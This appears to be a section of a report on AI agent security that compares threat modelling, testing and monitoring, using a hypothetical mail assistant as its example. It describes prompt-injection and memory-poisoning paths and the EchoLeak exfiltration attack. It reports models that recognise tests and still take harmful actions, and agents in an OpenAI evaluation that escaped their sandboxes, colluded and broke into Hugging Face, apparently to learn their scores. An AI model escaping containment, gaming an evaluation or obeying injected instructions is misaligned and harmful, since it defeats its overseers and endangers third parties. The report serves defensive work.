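The mail assistant's owners could check for this by running the same attacks with and without a sentence telling the model that the test concerns hidden instructions. If adding the sentence lowers the attack success rate from 3% to 0.5%, a low score may depend on the model guessing the purpose of the test. Equal rates would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have guessed the purpose without the sentence.

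Testers can also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this may become less reliable as AI systems get harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the decline in monitorability came faster than they expected.

Harmful behaviour in a test still matters when the model states that its surroundings are simulated. When Anthropic recreated one of the scenarios in a simulation after the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in reality. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even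 in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model's reasoning says about simulation.

A deterministic check, such as code that blocks requests to unlisted web addresses, works the same way whether or not the model detects signs of a test. A test of that code therefore predicts its behaviour in use, as long as the company deploys the same code with the same list. This is an advantage of moving protections out of the model, even for someone who trusts tests more than design-time threat modelling.

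### The price of testing everything together

Testers can reply that most of these complaints are about incomplete tests. They can give the copy the real permissions, switch on the safeguards, connect the same mail program, and keep its memory between sessions. Such a test would catch the courier's email, clear the gullible sorting model, and measure *o* and *c* together. It should predict failures much better than a test of the model alone, at least for the situations it includes.

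It also takes much longer. Suppose the testers try 20 wordings on each of the mail assistant's twelve paths and repeat each one five times, for 1,200 trials. The 600 trials that use the memory need two sessions each, one to plant the note and one to see what it does, so the total is 1,800 sessions. At two minutes a session, that is 60 hours of running time. Agents that do longer work take far longer to test. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours, and 1,800 sessions of ten hours would take a single copy about two years.

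Testers can run many copies at once, but someone has to build them, restore the records after each trial and check the unclear results. A new model may mean repeating the whole programme. After a smaller change, testers can use the threat model to narrow the work. If a sales manager adds the free-text notes field, for example, they can start with the six paths it creates.

A realistic test can also harm real people, as Anthropic's exercises did, if the copy of the system has a working mail account and open web access. Disconnecting the copy protects them but removes some of the services that made the test realistic. The testers could substitute imitation websites and mailboxes, but this takes more work and gives the model more clues that it is being tested.

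These tests also come late. By the time the prototype is complete enough for a test to show that its memory lets strangers change delivery addresses, other features may depend on that memory. Threat modelling could have identified the problem while the design was still a sketch.

A pilot can show whether the test copy was realistic. The company could let the assistant draft replies to real mail for a month, without fetching web pages or changing records, while employees check and send every message. If the tests predicted that 2% of drafts would contain another customer's details, the company should find about ten such mistakes in 500 drafts. If it finds 40, the copy is missing something about real correspondence, and the drafts may show what. This works for ordinary mistakes, but it may not check predictions about attacks, because a month of mail may not include any.

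## Which risks each approach finds

Design analysis, testing and monitoring overlap more for some risks than for others. For example, a team would look for a missing permission check and a false statement about a product's safety in different places and at different times.

The findings also differ in certainty. A threat model can show that a harm is possible, a test that it happens under test conditions, and a log that it has happened to a real customer. If a complete diagram contains no path to an action, no attacker can reach that action. A test that finds no problems only puts an upper limit on the success rate of attacks like those tested, and a month of monitoring without incidents may be very weak evidence of safety.

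### Ten risks compared

The ratings in this table are judgements rather than measurements. "Strong" means a competent team would usually find the problem if it looked, "partial" means the team would find some cases or only part of the problem, and "weak" means the team would mostly miss it.

| Risk | Threat modelling, from the first sketch | Testing, once a prototype runs | Monitoring, after launch |
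|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Strong: a list of tools and credentials settles it | Partial: testers learn what an attacker can do with the permissions they try | Partial: logs show which permissions nobody uses |
| Untrusted content reaching a sensitive action | Strong on whether a path exists, weak on how often an attack succeeds | Strong on how often the attempted attacks succeed | Partial: some attempts leave traces, perhaps only after one has succeeded |
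| Missing separation between users | Strong if the diagram includes everything that users share | Strong if testers use several accounts | Partial: a planted phrase or a customer's complaint may reveal it |
| Poisoned memory | Strong on the path | Partial: many tests end before a false note has any effect | Partial: logs identify the source, perhaps weeks later |
| Supply-chain compromise | Partial: the diagram can show what a bad component could reach | Weak: the bad component may arrive after the test | Partial: odd behaviour or a public warning may reveal it |
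| Coding errors | Weak: the diagram shows only where an error would matter most | Strong for the kinds of error that testers or code scanners look for | Partial: crashes and outsiders' reports reveal some |
| Harmful or false answers | Weak: the team learns only where a wrong answer would do harm | Strong on how often they occur, for the questions asked | Partial: someone has to know the right answer |
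| Rare model behaviour | Weak on whether it occurs, though the design can limit the harm | Weak: there are too few trials | Strong in a very large product, weak in a small one |
| Misuse by legitimate users | Partial: the team can list permitted actions that could do harm | Weak: the system works as intended | Strong on patterns over weeks, weak on motives |
| Change after release | Partial: written assumptions show which changes matter | Partial: testers have to know that something changed | Strong on the effects, weak on the cause |

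For seven of the ten risks, one approach is clearly better than the others at finding the problem. Threat modelling is best at finding excessive permissions and poisoned memory, testing at finding coding errors and false answers, and monitoring at finding rare behaviour, misuse and later changes. A company that dropped any of the three would lose its best way of finding at least two kinds of problem.

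None of the four approaches is strong at finding supply-chain compromise. Suppose the mail assistant uses an open-source library to read PDF attachments, and someone slips hostile code into the library's next version. The threat model may show that the library runs next to the database credentials and should be moved, but it won't show whether the new version is safe. Testers won't find the hostile code if they finish before that version arrives. The technology news site VentureBeat describes a compromised package that was on PyPI, a public store of Python software, for only 40 minutes and still affected companies across the industry. In VentureBeat's view, no single vendor's red-teaming of its model would have caught it.

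The entries for rare behaviour depend on how many interactions each approach can observe. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 interactions, a company needs to observe about 300,000. Testers who need two minutes for each would take 10,000 hours. To reach that number, the mail assistant would take 600 days at 500 messages a day, and a product with a million interactions a day would take a little over seven hours. The large product's owners would still have to notice the event among the others, and false alarms make that difficult.

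Misuse by legitimate users is hard to find in a test because nothing fails. An employee who asks the mail assistant for a former partner's address is using a permitted function, and the assistant answers correctly. A log may show 40 lookups of the same customer with no related correspondence, which is suspicious, but the employee may have been handling a long complaint by phone. The designers could make the code refuse any lookup without an open case, but only if they anticipated the misuse.

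Two approaches are rated strong at finding missing separation between users, but each rating depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. Testers have to use more than one account, because a tester with only one will never receive another employee's saved answer. Designers will find the problem only if their diagram includes the store of saved answers as well as the memory.

### Older comparisons from ordinary software

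Researchers studying conventional software found that different techniques reveal different vulnerabilities. In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) examined three electronic health record systems using four techniques: manual attacks that followed a written plan, improvised manual attacks, attacks by automated tools, and static analysis, in which tools read the source code without running it.

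No technique found every type of vulnerability, and different techniques found largely different vulnerabilities. Planned manual testing found the most design flaws, static analysis found the most coding errors, and automated attacks found the most vulnerabilities per hour. Testing can evidently find design flaws, but only after the system has been built.

Elder and colleagues later used the same four techniques on OpenMRS, a much larger medical records system. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), they report that each technique again found vulnerabilities that the others missed. But the ranking by speed changed, with improvised testing the fastest in the early results that Elder gives in *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021). Twelve students used each technique, and several thought they had done better at improvising because they knew more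 about security and OpenMRS by then.

*Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts* (Elder, 2024) found that using more techniques can improve the results, but that practitioners often consider fewer to be enough. Elder also notes that, because every technique misses something, it is unclear how researchers could compile a complete list for measuring coverage.

None of these comparisons included threat modelling or production monitoring. Their results make it more plausible that those two approaches would also find different problems, but the comparisons test only the table's entries for coding errors and, to some extent, design flaws.

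### Familiar weaknesses in AI software

GitHub security advisories each describe a software vulnerability and the versions that contain it. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms related to language models, and looked at the type of coding weakness each one named. Two of the researchers also classified a random sample of 100 by hand using OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, allowing more than one label per advisory.

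They found no new type of coding weakness. The most common types, all familiar from ordinary software, let an outsider's text run as code or a command, or let a program load malicious data as if it were safe.

The labels from OWASP's list describe the same flaws at the level of the architecture:

| OWASP category | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
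| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Ten of the 18 advisories about prompt injection also involved excessive agency. The mail assistant could have a flaw that combines the two, for example if its lookup tool pasted whatever the model sent into a database command. A code scanner would report the unsafe command, and a threat model would show a path from a stranger's email to the database. An engineer who reads only the scanner's report may not realise that strangers can reach that line of code, and the threat model doesn't show which line to fix.

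Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three threat modelling methods on a real email system. All three missed the two most common labels here but found data and model poisoning, which is much rarer.

The figure of 44 may overstate how often the supply chain is the main problem. The advisories describe flaws in software packages, and any such flaw is a supply-chain problem for the companies that install the package. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them, so companies could not solve those problems by updating.

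Misinformation may be absent from the data because of what people report, as Shifat and colleagues accept, and not because AI products rarely give false answers. Maintainers publish advisories mainly about flaws in code. The data also covers only vulnerabilities that someone found and disclosed, and the study didn't analyse how that happened. It therefore supports treating coding errors as a large part of AI risk, but it can't show which approach finds the most vulnerabilities.

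### A threat model that directed a code search

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the methods by using STRIDE to decide what to look for in source code. It studies OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and can use the files, browser, messages and saved credentials there.

In one threat-modelling study of an AI agent, researchers drew a data flow diagram and marked three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts outside services. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation could follow, and which code stood between the two. They identified five categories of weakness, including unsafe handling of prompts and missing checks on who is making a request.

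The researchers then studied 229 published OpenClaw advisories and wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, to find code with similar weaknesses. They tested the rules on 217 later advisories that they hadn't seen while writing them. This table shows the share of those advisories that each scanner detected:

| Scanner | Standard rules | With the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
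| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The standard rules mostly describe mistakes in ordinary web applications and miss many in agent-specific code, such as code that assembles prompts or writes to memory. For one class of file-handling error, Semgrep went from detecting none of 15 advisories to 13.

On a current version of OpenClaw, Semgrep with the added rules produced 3,473 warnings. The researchers checked 25, and only three matched the weakness the rule described. For CodeQL, it was also three out of 25. At five minutes per warning, the Semgrep warnings alone would take a team about 290 hours to read.

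The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. An advisory counted as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the problem, so a scanner that gives more warnings will find more advisories by chance. CodeQL's standard rules produced 216 warnings on the current code, from the searches that finished in time, compared with 3,756 after the researchers added theirs. If those 3,756 warnings were spread at random over the 16,433 files, and a typical fix changed four files, about 60% of fixes would include a flagged file by chance. The four is a guess, and real warnings cluster in certain files, so the effect is probably weaker. Comparing the results with the same number of random warnings would show how much of the gain is real.

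It is also unclear how much STRIDE contributed, because the researchers used it to help choose where to look but learned what the mistakes looked like from past advisories.

The rules worked least well on code that looks correct unless the reader knows what its developers intended. For example, a list of blocked web addresses may lack one that should be on it. With the added rules, the scanners detected only 37.5% and 50% of the advisories about incomplete lists. A threat model could supply some of the missing information if it records who should be able to do what. The researchers also left denial of service out of their categories because it generally appears only when the software runs, and finding it then requires testing.

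### Security tools that weren't secure

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source agents that people use to probe other systems for weaknesses. They imagined that the target's owner fought back, with control of the target but no knowledge of the agent or its user. With the agents' optional protections switched on, the attacker could still get from the part of the agent that deals with the target to the user's own computer in 10 of the 12.

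The causes were mostly architectural. Components weren't properly separated, and many had more privileges than they needed. Three of the tools had no isolated environment for the agent, which a simple diagram would have shown. The other nine had one, but seven of them still failed.

A design review could therefore have found much of this before anyone wrote the code. But the testers also found that the deception worked almost every time, even with models as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. No diagram shows this, and a developer who had only a diagram might have accepted the weak separation, believing that a good model wouldn't fall for the trick.

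Pasquini and colleagues found that these flaws are common in this kind of software, but they tested only finished tools, so their result can't show whether the developers skipped threat modelling or did it badly. The researchers recommend designing such tools on the assumption that the model will act maliciously, which is close to Brauchler's advice.

### EchoLeak

Outside researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, through testing. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the problem and reported no known use of it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, one class lower, so experts who knew what the flaw was still disagreed about its severity.

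Threat modelling could have found the vulnerability in Copilot, which combined all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: strangers' email, private data and a way to send that data out. In a German talk, *Vier grüne Häkchen, trotzdem gehackt*, Schneider (2026) states that every component had passed its security review, although this is an outsider's description of Microsoft's reviews.

The relevant arrow on the diagram is easy to find once people know how the data got out, so a fairer test is what Microsoft knew beforehand. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier vulnerability in the same product, discovered in February 2024, that also allowed an outsider's email to cause private data to be sent to an outside server. The main difference was that the earlier attack required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in July 2024.

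Microsoft therefore had a working example of this kind of path well before EchoLeak. A team that added it to its threat model would have had good reason to look for other ways data could leak, including ones that need no click. Microsoft's engineers may have done that and relied on a filter to block the paths they found. In that case, their mistake was in choosing the protection, and a longer list of threats wouldn't have helped.

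Customers could not rely on their own monitoring to reveal such attacks. In ShadowLeak, a related vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the data left from the provider's servers, so a customer's browser and security software might have had no record of it. When only the provider can check for attacks, the reliability of a report of no known attacks depends on how thoroughly the provider checked.

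### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in products to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

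The agents in all the sandboxes could fetch software packages from the same internal service. The service wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of that evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents used the service to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

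Hugging Face detected the break-in through production monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model helps separate real security signals from noise, and that a combination of signals revealed the intruder. By then the intruder had obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI found evidence of its own role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

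OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had noticed related activity much earlier. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders of incident response still didn't grasp the importance of the messages in early July |
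| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Staff found that someone had taken control of the service, shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew of, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
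| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and discovered the connection the next day |

A data flow diagram of the test environment would have shown every sandbox connected to one service, and that service connected to the outside world. Sandboxes that can all read from and write to the same store are not isolated from one another. A team could have concluded this without predicting what the agents would write. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that the agents did not need such access. People or other agents could have put the packages where the tested agents could only read them.

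Keirstead said this after the attack. In the spring, the same arrow would have been one of many. OpenAI had considered uncontrolled internet traffic and had introduced the internal service partly to keep the sandboxes from contacting public sites directly. A reasonable team might have listed the shared service as a threat and given it a low priority. That priority is much harder to defend after 26 May, because by then staff had seen agents use the service in this way. The Stack also cites a *Financial Times* report that someone had warned OpenAI, after earlier testing, that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

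The events of early July show the difference between a vulnerability and a threat. Staff fixed a vulnerability in the package service, and the day after the evaluations resumed, agents got out through another one. No threat model would have listed either vulnerability, because both were unknown. But the threat that agents would reach the internet through the package service was the same before and after the repair, and a team that had written it down would have had a reason to remove the connection.

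The break-in happened during a test of the models' hacking ability, not of the sandbox's strength. Attackers told to escape from the sandbox would have tested its strength, and OpenAI is now working towards having AI agents do this continuously. Tests of the same models under product conditions might have been falsely reassuring, because OpenAI found in a later evaluation that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

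The evaluation also contained a hazard that needed no attacker. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An analyst using STPA might have asked what a persistent agent does when it can't finish its task.

Stronger isolation may not be enough for future agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI wants several independent controls for each security objective because its agents found flaws nobody knew about.

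OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the incident is an easy test because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying it. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from this monitor is false. If the same rule had applied to the security tool's alert on 27 June, staff would probably have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

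## Threat modelling within an assurance programme

Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, one team at OpenAI saw a warning sign, but the leaders of incident response missed its importance. A good assurance programme stops findings from getting lost like this. It is planned, repeated work that gives a company reasons to trust a system, with rules about who must be told of a finding and what they must then do.

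### What each kind of work passes to the others

A threat model gives testers the attack paths to try and the details their copy of the system must reproduce. It also gives the people who set up monitoring a list of assumptions, each of which may need a log entry or an alert.

Testers can tell the threat modellers how often an attack works, and they sometimes find routes missing from the threat model. After launch, harmless versions of their successful attacks can test the alerts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend using threat models to define evaluation scenarios, then using the results to validate existing controls and develop stronger ones.

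Logs show how the system behaves in production. If the mail assistant contacts a server that isn't on the diagram, the diagram is wrong. If it hasn't changed a customer record in three months, the company can probably remove that permission. Real hostile emails also make good test cases, since they show what attackers actually try.

Different people usually do the threat modelling, red-teaming, evaluations and production monitoring, so they need an organised way to share findings. A simple one is to keep a single entry for each threat that they all read and update.

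### One threat from first entry to final decision

One threat is that a stranger's email makes the mail assistant send out customer data. Its entry in the threat model starts with the ways the data could leave. The model could put the data in an email, in a web address it fetches, in the address of an image that loads on an employee's screen, or in a link the employee clicks. It could do so immediately, or a note in its memory could carry the instruction into a later session. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 paths, whereas a team that counted only the assistant's tools would have listed four.

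The team then changes the design so that a hijacked model can do less. Ordinary code enforces these rules:

- The client matches the sender's address to a customer and opens only that customer's record.
- If the client has opened a record, the reply goes only to the email address in it. Someone who forges a customer's address gets nothing, because the real customer receives the reply.
- The assistant fetches only exact addresses of the company's own pages.
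- It saves no notes from sessions in which the model has read outside text.
- Employees see drafts as plain text, without images or clickable links.

The assistant can no longer answer a parent company's questions about the orders of two subsidiaries, so an employee has to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications, from simple assistants to software engineering agents, and think that restrictions of this general kind can provide meaningful security without making an agent too limited to use.

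Testers next try to defeat the rules. They measure how often a harmful action gets past the checks, so they don't need to fool the model and can replace it with a short program that requests whatever an attacker would want. Fifty hostile requests on each of the eight paths make 400, which should take minutes because no model has to run. The testers should still try some attacks on the real model, because it may use the system in ways that their program doesn't.

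Suppose the program finds one leak. An employee had asked the assistant to remember a large customer's discount. The client loaded that note while answering someone else, and the reply included the discount. The rule about notes had stopped outsiders from writing to the memory, but it hadn't limited which notes the model could read. The team adds a rule that the client loads only notes filed under the customer it is answering, and updates the entry.

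The alert runs on the mail server, so a bug in the client can't disable both the checks and the alert. It searches each outgoing message for phone numbers, order numbers and other details belonging to a customer other than the recipient, and holds any message that contains them. Two customers at the same firm may share a phone number, which would cause false alerts. If this happened once in 500 messages, an employee would have about one alert a day to review. The search would miss a remark such as "your main competitor ordered twice as much".

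The entry also needs an owner with the authority to switch the assistant off. This might be the head of customer service, with a deputy for holidays. An engineer can maintain the checks, but shouldn't have to decide how much risk the company takes with its customers' data.

One remaining risk is that a criminal has taken over a customer's mailbox. The assistant would send that customer's data to the correct address, and no alert would fire. The owner accepts this risk for order details, because an employee answering by hand could make the same mistake, but doesn't accept it for bank details and has the engineers remove them from the records the assistant can open. The decision lapses after six months, or sooner if something important changes.

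### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure, with evidence for each claim. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that the argument should be auditable, meaning that someone else can check it. For this threat, "it cannot happen" is too vague to check. A more precise version looks like this:

- **Claim:** an outsider's email cannot make the assistant send a customer's data anywhere except to that customer's address on file.
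  - **The company knows the relevant paths.** The evidence is the threat model, which a second team has compared with the running system.
  - **The checks on those paths work.** The evidence is the test results.
  - **The assumptions still hold.** The evidence comes from monitoring and from records of changes.

The argument needs all three sub-claims. If the company is 90% sure of each, it can be 73% sure of all three if its doubts are independent, and between 70% and 90% sure if they are connected. These figures describe confidence in the argument, not the chance of a leak, since a sub-claim can be false without anyone exploiting the gap. They help the company decide where to work next. If it is 99% sure of its checks but only 80% sure that it knows the paths, more testing of the same checks can't raise its overall confidence above 80%.

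#### A path that nobody listed

The design above lets a stranger obtain a customer's order history. The stranger poses as the customer and asks the assistant to update the email address on file. The assistant has permission to change records, so it does. The next day the stranger writes from the new address and asks for the order history. The client opens one record and sends the reply to the address in it, as the rules require.

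The team missed this path because it trusted the address on file, although an outsider could change it through the assistant. As soon as someone notices, the owner should stop the assistant from changing contact details. The team can then search the logs for address changes followed by requests for data, and look for other fields that the checks rely on.

The first sub-claim would be easier to support if a firewall let the client connect only to the mail server, the company's website and the firm that hosts the model. The team would then need to examine only three connections, rather than think of every possible way out. The firewall doesn't cover employees' computers, so they would still need the plain-text rule.

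#### A check that passes the wrong test

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, a check that tracks where each value in a tool call came from. It can stop a hostile email from setting the recipient of a message. Its guarantee holds only if someone has correctly specified which values matter for each tool. It doesn't cover harmful text inside a field where free text is allowed, or a dangerous tool call that uses only trusted values.

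The recipient check could therefore pass thousands of tests while correctly addressed replies contained other customers' data. The tests would support the narrow claim that outsiders can't choose the recipient, but not the claim in the assurance case. After discovering this, the company should have employees send all replies until it has a check on the contents. It should also search past messages for leaks.

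An assurance case also has to state every assumption behind any mathematical proof it relies on. For example, Dongol's proof doesn't cover a model that uses a secret or a monitor's response to decide when to obey an injection. If the client tells the model which actions it has blocked, and the model uses that information to decide when to obey, the company can't rely on the proof.

#### An assumption that stops being true

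The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that approves purchases. Its owners grant it broad access to finances, email and contracts, and review its permissions only when they deploy it. Other agents gradually begin to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken every action.

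Something similar could happen to the mail assistant if an engineer gave the client extra database access for a weekend's maintenance and forgot to remove it. A program could compare the client's actual permissions with those in the threat model every night. If it found extra access, the company should revoke that access before asking who needed it. The company should also search the logs from the day the access began, because the assurance case has been unsupported since then.

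Monitoring can also fail because it is done in the wrong place. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a hijacked agent that has valid credentials and sends data out through its encrypted connection to a language model. Conventional security tools cannot easily interpret that traffic. For the mail assistant, a network monitor might show only a normal connection to an approved supplier, so the company needs to record the text in the client, before encryption.

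### Events that should reopen the threat model

| Event | Reason | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The model gains an action, and perhaps an exit for data | Every path that ends in the tool |
| A new data source | Outsiders may be able to write to it, or it may contain more sensitive data | Every path that starts there, and what each existing exit could now leak |
| A new permission | An old path can do more damage, although the diagram may look the same | The impact and the residual risk |
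| A new model version | It may obey different attacks or use its tools differently | Tests with the real model, and entries that rely on its behaviour |
| A changed setting or standing instruction | It may disable a check or put more data into the prompt | The checks that depend on it |
| A new supplier or software library | The code may have different flaws and connections | What the component can reach |
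| A new purpose or group of users | Different people may be at risk, and different laws may apply | The list of things to protect |
| An unexpected test result | The diagram may be wrong, or a check may not do what the team thought | The assumption behind the failed prediction |
| An incident or near miss | At least one sub-claim may have been false | All three sub-claims |
| A newly published attack | A route that seemed impractical may now be easy | Threats that the team gave a low priority |
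| A fixed date, such as every six months | Some changes happen without anyone reporting them | The diagram and the accepted risks |

Unexpectedly good results belong here too, since they may mean that the test is broken.

Most of these events need only a partial review. A new model version doesn't add a path to the mail assistant or change the code that restricts recipients, so the company can leave those entries alone and repeat the tests that used the real model. Adding a refund tool needs more design work but may not require new tests of unrelated functions.

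People will forget to report some changes, so the company should automate what it can. Its release software could reject any change to the assistant's tools or permissions that doesn't come with an updated entry in the threat model.

### What official documents ask for

The May 2026 guidance from cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) is advice. It divides the risks of AI agents into five categories, which apply to the mail assistant roughly as follows:

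- **Privilege:** the assistant can open the whole customer database when it needs one record.
- **Design and configuration:** the client checks a permission at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour:** the model obeys hidden text, or pursues its task in a way that nobody intended.
- **Structural:** a failure spreads between connected parts, such as from a false note to later replies.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish why the assistant sent a message.

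One leak could involve all five, so the categories are more useful for finding gaps in a threat model than for sorting its entries.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard. Its current version, 2.1.1, dates from December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. Provisions with "shall" are required for compliance, while those with "should" are recommendations. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

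The EU AI Act is law, but its Article 15 on security applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text.

The table compares the three by stage, with "must" for ETSI's "shall":

| Stage | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners (advice) | ETSI (voluntary standard) | AI Act, Article 15 (law for high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
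| Design | Anticipate threats, limit permissions and plan for human control | Must assess risks before deciding to build, and must grant only the permissions the system needs | Must design for an appropriate level of security |
| Development | Use threat models to define evaluations, and red-team the agent | Must test before release, and should use independent security testers | Must make the system resilient to outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities |
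| Deployment | Carry out threat modelling, and start with little access and autonomy | The organisation deploying the system must test it first | The same duties apply |
| Operation | Monitor continuously, and require human approval for high-impact actions | Must keep logs, should analyse them, and should test major updates like new models | Must keep performance and security consistent |

The agencies put threat modelling under deployment, but they also tell designers to understand threats and build in protections before development, and an appendix lists threat modelling under development as well. The deployment advice mainly addresses vendors and organisations that run agents, many of which receive a finished agent and have to work out what it could do in their own network. For the company that builds the mail assistant, deployment would be a late time to start threat modelling.

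The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would probably not connect the mail assistant to customer records. The agencies add that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", which is another reason to base an assurance case on deterministic checks where possible.

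ETSI is more specific about when to repeat threat modelling. Companies must analyse threats and manage the risks, and must do so again for any risk that arises when someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life. ETSI recommends regular reviews of the threat model but doesn't require them. Developers must tell the organisations that run their systems about any threats the developers can't resolve, so that those organisations can include them in their own threat models. A company that both builds and runs its mail assistant has both sets of responsibilities.

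#### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

Article 15 requires technical solutions that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention threat modelling. A provider could hardly choose these measures without some analysis of threats, but it can decide how to do that analysis.

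These duties haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications. For high-risk AI covered by certain EU product laws, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A dated threat model could help a company show whether that has happened.

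The same regulation confirms that a product can satisfy Article 15's security requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products, subject to the conditions in that Act. A company may therefore not have to prepare two sets of evidence.

The mail assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only answers customers, but it probably would be if the company also used it to sort job applications. Data protection law applies to its customers' personal data in either case.

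Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security provisions of Articles 15 and 55.

Standards should eventually make Article 15 more concrete. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft from two European standards organisations, has sections on linking threats to vulnerabilities and protections, events that trigger new tests, red-teaming and accepting risk. It would let a provider use an alternative to a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in writing. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German listing, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of public consultation.

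Companies can use the draft as a guide, but it has no legal effect yet. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that a standard on managing AI systems throughout their life cycle was approved. The Commission was expected to publish the reference to that standard later in 2026.

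### What to do first, and what it costs

A small firm might have one engineer and two working weeks to prepare the mail assistant for a pilot. It could spend the 80 hours like this:

1. List everything the assistant can read and do, and remove what the pilot doesn't need (4 hours).
2. Draw the system and trace the paths with someone from customer service (8 hours between them).
3. Write the deterministic checks (40 hours).
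4. Test them with a program in place of the model, then with the model (16 hours).
5. Set up the logs and one alert (12 hours).

The hours are only illustrative, but the order matters because removing a tool takes minutes and saves the work of checking, testing and monitoring it. A firm that began by hiring a red team might pay for attacks on functions it was about to remove. In the pilot, employees should send every message themselves, so that a missed threat does less harm.

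Threat modelling can be short, as it was for the city staff in New York. A small firm should probably start with a similarly short exercise and spend more time on whatever looks dangerous.

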